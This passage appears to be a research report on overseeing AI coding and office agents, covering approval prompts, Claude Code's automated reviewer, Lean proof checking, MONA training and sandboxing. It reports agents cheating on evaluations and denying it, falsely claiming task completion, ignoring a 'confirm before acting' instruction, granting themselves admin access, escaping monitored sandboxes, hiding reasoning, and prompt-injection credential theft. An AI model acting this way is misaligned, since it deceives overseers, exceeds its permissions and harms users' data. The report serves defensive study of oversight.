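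*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also careful about the actions they approve. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

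This measure makes people look rather careless because it counts anyone who was quick to approve just one of seven kinds of action. For individual kinds, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that approving a familiar, harmless action quickly can be sensible.

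Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful about approving actions than those who had not. Of those who had, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

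### Plans and single steps

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, since a plan is in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. But a higher rejection rate would be likely even if people were equally careful with both. A plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject a plan of n steps with probability

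1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a plan of 16 steps, this is 39%.

Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. The people who ask for a plan may be the ones who want to discuss it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they interrupt agents that have misunderstood the task, 54% said they interrupt agents that choose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% said they interrupt an agent that is about to run a risky command. People seem to pay more attention to an agent's direction, which a plan shows, than to danger.

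A fair test would plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic planted a dangerous command, and count how many people notice. Plans may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Plans also leave out details. The mail-order firm's employee would surely have approved a plan to delete customers who had not ordered for three years, because the mistake was in how the agent identified them.

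### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's work steps, about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

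Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier reposted from Anthropic, explains that the default at the time was to ask about every action, so part of the change may just be some users adjusting the settings to their taste.

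Even if Anthropic is right, stepping in can replace approval only when the user has time to do it. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but would probably be too late to stop an agent that deletes 40,000 records in a minute. The interruption rate also doesn't show why people interrupted, and in the survey they did so more often to correct the agent's approach than to prevent damage.

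### From "could check" to "will check"

For a prompt to stop a dangerous action, the person has to read it, recognise the danger and then refuse. So the share of dangerous actions that people stop is

share read × share recognised, of those read × share refused, of those recognised

If someone reads 60% of prompts properly, recognises 70% of the dangers in them and refuses 90% of those, they stop only about 38% of dangerous actions. The condition A ⊆ V implies that a supervisor could do all three, but doesn't determine how often they will.

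Most of the survey evidence points to reading as the difficulty, but recognising a problem is also hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the automatic checks did not reveal the fault, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

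These participants reviewed finished code, which takes longer than judging a command. But they also had the requirements and a way to run tests, so they had a real opportunity to find the faults. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%.

People may also recognise a problem with an action and approve it anyway. Yan's participants could see that a lounge pass cost $25 and that nobody had asked for it. A third of those asked to approve every action still let the assistant buy it, though some may have wanted the pass.

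In Anthropic's study, testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command 1,053 times. Each time, the command waited for an answer and the tester could have refused it, so the tester "could check" it in the usual sense, but 910 commands went through. A company that relies on approval prompts for safety therefore needs to know how often its own reviewers catch dangerous actions.

It is also harder to blame a supervisor for approving a command that most people in the same position would have approved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users now bear almost all the burden of oversight but have hardly any of the tools they would need to do it well. They want developers and employers to design for supervisors' attention and skills, and warn that long use of automation erodes those skills.

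### Asking less often and more clearly

Even if people get worse at catching dangerous commands with every prompt, showing them fewer prompts would probably not be enough on its own. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts might help more if people saw so few over months that they never got used to approving them, but a study of single sessions can't show this.

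Yan's experiment is a better test of asking only about actions that deserve attention. In the group with a model's help, the model prompted participants about only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven unnecessary ones. Unnecessary actions therefore made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for people who had to decide on every action, but the group with help was no better at refusing them.

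Asking for approval less often saves time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also says business users who adopted the automated reviewer produce about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it may have differed from the rest.

Clearer explanations have had disappointing results so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display for an agent that answers questions by using a web browser. The display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. These effect sizes are rough because the study had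 so few participants.

An explanation from the agent can also repeat the agent's mistake. In an earlier test by the same researchers, a participant had the agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two.

It would be safer for ordinary software to work out the effects of an action and show them in the prompt. A request to delete inactive customers looks harmless, but most employees would stop if the prompt showed that it would delete 40,000 records, thousands of them created this month. Wu and colleagues recommend these previews. They found that developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, possibly because a comparison gives them something definite to check. Careful people may also just be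 more likely to inspect comparisons, and the researchers leave it to future studies to test whether previews improve decisions.

### Testing the reviewers

A company could also use Anthropic's method to audit its reviewers. It could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, make sure that approving it does nothing, and tell the reviewer afterwards what they missed. Many firms already test staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way.

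There is a little evidence that such feedback might help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three pieces of code had performed before giving them three more tasks. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could account for some of the increase.

The effect of a warning may not last, however. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task without a fault came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that audits would have to be frequent.

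A company would also need frequent audits to measure one person's performance. A reviewer who caught 10 of 20 planted commands could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The company would learn more from a team's combined results. It would also need records of what its agents do and who approved it. Only 20% of the developers in the 203-user survey said they log or audit agents' actions.

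### Schulman's proposal

Schulman's "leash" would replace frequent requests with a few that require careful attention, using explanations and quizzes before consequential decisions. A quiz tests whether the person has read the request, since someone who only glanced at it will probably fail. Passing doesn't ensure a good decision, because the system that teaches the person also chooses what to tell them.

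The time required depends on how many decisions count as consequential. If the explanation and quiz take 12 minutes, one person can handle at most five decisions an hour. That might be acceptable for dismissing an employee or making a very large payment, but not for the dozens of commands in a programming session. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He expected strong pressure to abandon it, and he worried that regulators would use it to protect jobs by forbidding AI systems from doing things they should be allowed to do.

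Under this proposal, the model would decide when to ask, as agents already do to some extent. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of Anthropic's main findings, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it. A model can detect an ambiguity in an instruction even when the user hasn't noticed it.

But a model that has misunderstood its task, or is following an attacker's instructions, may not ask for approval. Yan mentions an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. The software around the model should therefore require approval for actions known to be dangerous, whether or not the model asks for it. The model's own questions would be most useful for decisions that nobody thought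 to put on the list of actions requiring approval.

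## Actions no person could perform but which can still be checked

Doing a task and checking it are separate abilities, and people often have only one of them. A rule that lets an agent do only what its supervisor could "also do and check" treats them as a single ability. Suppose someone wants two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 999,962,000,357. Trying the prime numbers in order would take more than 78,000 divisions, or about eight months of full-time work at one a minute. Checking that 999,979 × 999,983 is an answer takes one multiplication.

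Sometimes checking is harder. Reviewing the mail-order firm's 40,000 deletions one by one would take much longer than making them by hand.

The ability reading, A ⊆ C, therefore forbids a lot of work that a supervisor could easily check and allows a lot that no supervisor has time to check. The natural correction is to drop C and keep the checking condition, A ⊆ V. How much this would allow depends on how many tasks have a good check.

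### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics has the best checks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes it as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 25 working years to read it. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

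The proof is in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Many mathematicians choose Lean for Mathlib, its large library of checked results (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

A Lean proof derives each statement from axioms, definitions and earlier statements. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows one of a fixed set of logical rules. For example, a proof might need the fact that the square of an even number is even. If n is even, it can be written as 2k for some integer k, so n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is also even. The kernel confirms that each step follows from the ones before, and this check doesn't depend on why the proof's author wanted the fact or how it fits into the whole argument.

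Nobody has to follow every line of the proof, because a single invalid step makes the check fail, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. People do need to trust the kernel, the program that checks the proof, but it is tiny compared with the proof, and they can run several kernels written by different programmers. One of these, nanoda, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

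Kernels can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked to. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

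### What people still had to check

A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. If the formal version didn't allow for the exceptions, it would be false. A version that covered only points meeting some impossible condition would be true but worthless, and a kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

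People therefore had to read the statement, which is much less work than reading the proof. The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The Lean community then used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Rubinstein also searched the source files for unproved assumptions and found that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The final checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, because Lean source files can contain code that runs during checking, and malicious code might have interfered with the result.

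This precaution matters because a valid Lean file can prove less than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone relies on such code. According to a passage from that post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network for mathematicians, the code in about 38 of 290 cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could still have been misled.

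Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman accepts such results but would not claim to know that they are true without having studied them. Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it with Lean. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of AI models, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. However, a supervisor who only has to decide whether to accept a result doesn't need to understand it that well. The proof satisfies A ⊆ V but clearly fails A ⊆ C, and forbidding it for that failure would not have made anyone safer.

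### Why most work has no such checker

Checking a proof is unusually safe as well as unusually reliable, because a wrong proof has no effect before the kernel checks it, while a wrong payment or deletion takes effect as soon as the agent makes it.

Most tasks also lack a formal statement of what counts as success. If the mail-order firm's agent had written its misreading of empty "last order" fields into a formal specification, a checker could have proved that it deleted exactly the 40,000 records the specification called for. A good specification would have to define "inactive" and list everything that must stay unchanged. It might also depend on facts outside the computer, such as whether a customer has a complaint pending.

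AI may make formal checks practical for more work, as it has in mathematics, where writing a proof in Lean used to be very laborious. That would help most with well-defined parts of engineering, such as a sorting routine, and much less with choosing a supplier or replying to an angry customer.

Programmers mainly rely on tests, which run the code on chosen examples and compare the results with the expected ones. If a fault affects a share f of possible inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

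(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a hundred random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Well-chosen tests do better, but someone has to think of them. A single example with an empty "last order" field would have exposed the mail-order agent's mistake.

An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with the results of hidden tests that the agents had not written. In one experiment, OpenAI's Codex CLI passed its own tests in all 36 steps. In 11 of those steps, it reported that the task was complete although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. It had added a requirement nobody had asked for. Claude Code claimed completion 18 times in 180 steps and made no such false claim.

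Tests that people write can also be wrong. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for training coding agents, analysed 179 wrong verdicts, 136 of them from tests that people had written. Of the 179 verdicts, 124 failed safe code and 55 passed vulnerable code. Some tests required behaviour unrelated to security, and others checked nothing of substance.

Agents may also try to pass a test without doing the work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it kept trying, eventually attempting to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI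 treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection program may have missed some cases.

Written policies can prevent some problems that tests miss, because they can forbid an action in advance, such as deleting backups or sending passwords outside the company. Ordinary software, such as Progent, can enforce precise policies like "no payment over $500". Enforcing a policy like "do not delete anything the user did not mean to delete" takes judgement, and companies increasingly use another AI model for this.

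### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although sessions started by a script did not. Anthropic described the design in March, when the reviewer was its Sonnet 4.6 model. An action goes through up to five steps:

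1. If the action only reads or searches, or if it matches a narrow rule that the user has written, Claude Code allows it without review.
2. Claude Code also allows changes to files inside the project folder, since programmers can usually inspect these later with software that records each version.
3. All other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the use of outside tools. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
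4. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a mistaken agent might persuade it that an action was safe. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans them and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

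If an agent cancels job 123, a reviewer that sees neither the agent's messages nor the tools' output can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. Anthropic nevertheless found that the reviewer was worse at catching excessive actions when it saw both. When the reviewer didn't see the user's messages, it missed fewer excessive actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

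More than 20 standard rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass review on shared systems. The reviewer also has to decide what the user authorised, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might belong to someone else.

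Anthropic later added a class of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secret data outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic also gives the reviewer more facts about the project, such as whether the agent is about to send code to a public destination. Inside Anthropic, auto mode has stopped an agent that needed read-only access to billing records but tried to give itself full administrative control.

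### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how the second look changes the reviewer's mistakes.

| Actions tested | Mistake counted | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Excessive action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
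| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Leak allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the unnecessary blocks but more than doubles the misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the full system would block about four harmless actions for each dangerous one that came up. The quick check alone would block 85 harmless actions, and many users would probably switch it off.

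The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could be between about 9% and 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

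Apollo Research then tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, partly because it caught more of the attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set that Anthropic was never given, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped against unfamiliar attacks of a similar kind. It is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

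*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result, a miss rate of 81.0%. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine jobs in live software systems, such as cleaning up old files. The user's aim was clear, but the request left some doubt about which items it covered, how many, or how risky the job was. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the overall counts, and the published percentages are enough to work out the rest.

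| | Reviewer examined | Reviewer did not examine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |

The 93 actions the reviewer never examined were changes to files inside the project folder. Anthropic lets these through because programmers can usually reverse them, but in this study they sometimes had the same effect as a command the reviewer would have examined. Having the reviewer examine these changes too would not have been enough, because it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

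Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The miss rate on ordinary work should be lower. They also tested an early version of the reviewer, which Anthropic has since given more information. But ambiguous requests, such as the mail-order employee's, are common at work. The miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, for requests about a single object and fell to 77.6% for the broadest requests, so the reviewer was somewhat better at detecting bulk actions.

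### Why the comparison of flagged sessions is hard to interpret

A company needs to compare auto mode with the manual approval it replaces to judge which is safer, since a miss rate describes only auto mode. In the study of 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer caught many more dangerous commands than people did. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval.

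These are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, and the company doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions they flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 would contain serious harm. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions make a flag more likely, 72 would. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

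If users kept manual approval for riskier work, manual approval would look worse than it is. But agents in auto mode work longer without interruption, so they have more chances to do harm in each session, which would make auto mode look worse. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and neither figure includes harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

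A company could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning similar work to the two modes and examining a random sample of sessions from each. Until someone does this, the comparison is weak support for auto mode, and the controlled study is better evidence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Whether an AI reviewer only moves the problem

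If people can't check an agent and another AI model does it instead, somebody has to check that model too. With Lean, this chain of checks ends because the kernel is small, its rules are fixed, and Breitner could prove a checker correct. Nobody can prove an AI reviewer correct, so a company can only measure how often it fails.

Even so, a reviewer with known weaknesses can prevent a lot of harm. If one in every 1,000 actions an agent attempts is dangerous, and the reviewer misses 17% of the dangerous ones, 17 get through in every 100,000 actions, compared with 100 without the reviewer. The reviewer's job is easier than the agent's because it only judges one action at a time. It also doesn't tire, and a company can test it on thousands of examples before relying on it.

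That calculation assumes that the agent's dangerous actions resemble the ones used to measure the reviewer. This is reasonable for honest mistakes. The assumption fails if the agent selects actions the reviewer is likely to allow. The reviewer might then stop very few of them. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is less reassuring. It cites recent incidents, one of them during the institute's own testing, in which AI systems did not behave as intended.

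The institute studies monitorability, meaning how well people or programs can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read that reasoning. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content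 out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This is relevant to auto mode, whose reviewer doesn't read the agent's reasoning either. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. It was also a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it had been told to escape, an instruction that an agent at work doesn't have.

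Written reasoning will probably become less useful for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better-trained base models can do more without written reasoning, and that later training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects the same decline.

The objection is therefore strongest when a reviewer is a company's only protection from an agent trying to avoid detection. It is much weaker when the reviewer only has to catch mistakes, where auto mode's errors seem tolerable for many tasks. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In its tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Limits on permissions also help, since they don't depend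 on a model's judgement.

Outside tests of the reviewers would help companies decide how far to trust them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out that AI developers often build monitors from their own models, so an agent and its monitor may share blind spots. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents. Coverage deserves a separate test because over a third of the actions in the stress test by Ji and colleagues never reached the reviewer.

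### Rewarding steps that an overseer can judge

Another approach is to train agents so that they have less incentive to do things an overseer would miss. In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ordinarily, a step gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as its own. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for three successive steps, training favours a first step that leads to a high value of

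r₁ + r₂ + r₃

An agent may therefore learn a first step that seems pointless or harmless but makes it possible to cheat at the third. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the first step. The overseer instead judges how useful the step looks for the task as a whole and gives it an approval score, a₁, so that training favours a high value of

r₁ + a₁

The agent can still learn to plan ahead if the overseer can see the value of each step. But it gains nothing from preparing a trick whose purpose the overseer doesn't recognise, because the reward for the trick isn't credited to the step that prepared it.

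In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its reward rose while the true quality of its programs fell. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera and collect extra reward under ordinary training, but not under MONA. MONA prevented the cheating without anybody having to detect it, which makes the method attractive if monitoring is getting harder.

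MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its merits. A program learning the board game Go by ordinary trial and error may discover a move that experts consider a mistake but that wins the game 50 moves later. If those experts were its overseers under MONA, it would probably never learn to play that move. Someone also has to provide the approval scores, and a poor overseer will reward poor steps. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The experiments used tasks of only two steps or very simple simulated worlds, so it is still unclear how much MONA would reduce performance on long office or programming tasks.

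MONA is less restrictive than A ⊆ C, because an overseer may recognise a good step without being able to think of it or carry it out. But MONA would have been a poor way to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis if mathematicians had needed to see the point of every intermediate result. They didn't need to, because Lean could check the finished proof.

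## Sandboxes, copies and actions that can be undone

Companies can make much of an agent's work as harmless as an unchecked proof, at least at first, by having the agent do it in a sandbox or on a copy. They can also make sure they can undo its changes. These measures limit the harm an agent's mistakes can do, whether or not its supervisor could have done the same work. An agent in a sandbox can work far faster than any person and use skills its supervisor lacks.

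### Inside a sandbox

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work, runs the code it writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. Suppose someone asks it to combine a year of sales spreadsheets into one report. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the limits that would apply:

1. The user chooses a folder. Code in the virtual machine can see that folder and one with Claude's settings, but no other files on the computer. A setting can make the folder read-only, or allow every change except deletion.
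2. The code can connect only to network addresses on an approved list.
3. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a token with narrower permissions for that session. Cancelling the token leaves the user's own access intact.
4. The agent saves the report in the chosen folder, where the user can open it.

The agent could still damage the spreadsheets in that folder. The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers has stricter controls on how results leave the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent uses a limited credential to send its changes to a program outside the sandbox. That program checks that the changes are going only to the branch (a separate line of work on a project) set for the session, then adds the real credential and sends them to GitHub.

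A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can alter any file could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not have caught it, because the request came from the agent's own user. Limits on which files the agent could read and which network addresses it could reach would still have worked, because they don't depend on anyone's intentions.

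However, a list of approved addresses can allow more than it seems to. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the service's address was on the list. Anthropic now blocks requests to its service that don't carry the session's token.

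### What isolation saves and costs

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands run without approval as long as they stay within its limits. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, but that figure measures interruptions, not harm. A person who sees fewer prompts may still approve a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did even early in their sessions. That mistake can do much less harm if the command runs inside the sandbox.

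The main drawbacks of a sandbox are that it takes effort to set up and blocks some work. On Linux, a user first has to install two extra packages, according to Anthropic's documentation. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability, and says that anything needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

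Cowork shows how such exceptions build up. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved the local programs that supply tools, partly because some had to reach databases on the user's computer. Isolation also kept security teams' software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but this is less useful than watching live.

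Anthropic recommends choosing the strength of a sandbox by how well its user can judge the agent's actions. Claude Code can ask a programmer to approve an exception, because most programmers can read commands. Office workers often can't read them, so Cowork's original design had no way to approve exceptions. This is a more sensible way to account for the supervisor's ability than A ⊆ C, which limits the agent to actions the supervisor can also take. A supervisor who understands less of the work gets an agent with tighter limits on its effects, but the agent can still do work that the supervisor could not.

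### Deleting the records from a copy

The mail-order firm's agent can't do its job in an empty sandbox, because it needs the customer records. The firm could give it a copy of the database and proceed as follows:

1. The database software makes the copy. This can be almost instant if the copy shares its unchanged data with the original, as Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, explains for the database company Neon.
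2. The agent deletes 40,000 records from the copy. The sandbox blocks its network access, since the copy contains real customers' details.
3. Ordinary software compares the copy with the live database. It reports 40,000 deletions, including 6,000 customers who joined this month.
4. The employee sees that something is wrong and explains what an empty "last order" field means. The agent tries again on a fresh copy and deletes 31,000 records.
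5. The employee inspects a random sample of those 31,000.
6. The software applies the deletions to the live database, leaving out anyone who has ordered since the firm made the copy. It keeps the deleted records for 30 days.

The sample can be fairly small. If 1% of the deletions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only a 5% chance of containing no mistakes, by the same formula as for random tests. Checking 300 records at 15 seconds each takes 75 minutes. If the employee finds no mistakes, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the deletions are wrong.

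Up to about 310 customers' records might still be deleted by mistake. The firm can restore them for customers who complain within 30 days, but not for someone who notices after six weeks, so it should set the recovery period by how long mistakes usually take to be discovered.

*Cordon* (2026) builds this kind of staging into software for agents. It groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, whose effects it can hold back and cancel together. In 15 trials, cancelling took a median of about four milliseconds. On 45 risky workflows, rejecting dangerous transactions reduced the average task time from 25.6 to 23.6 seconds, but only because the agent stopped before finishing. Most of the workflows that became slower involved many deletions, like the mail-order firm's.

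### When an action can really be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say in *Can You Undo It?* that things can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible already has the power to put it back without help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. For example, an audit log may record what an employee's agent deleted, but the employee may not have permission to restore it.

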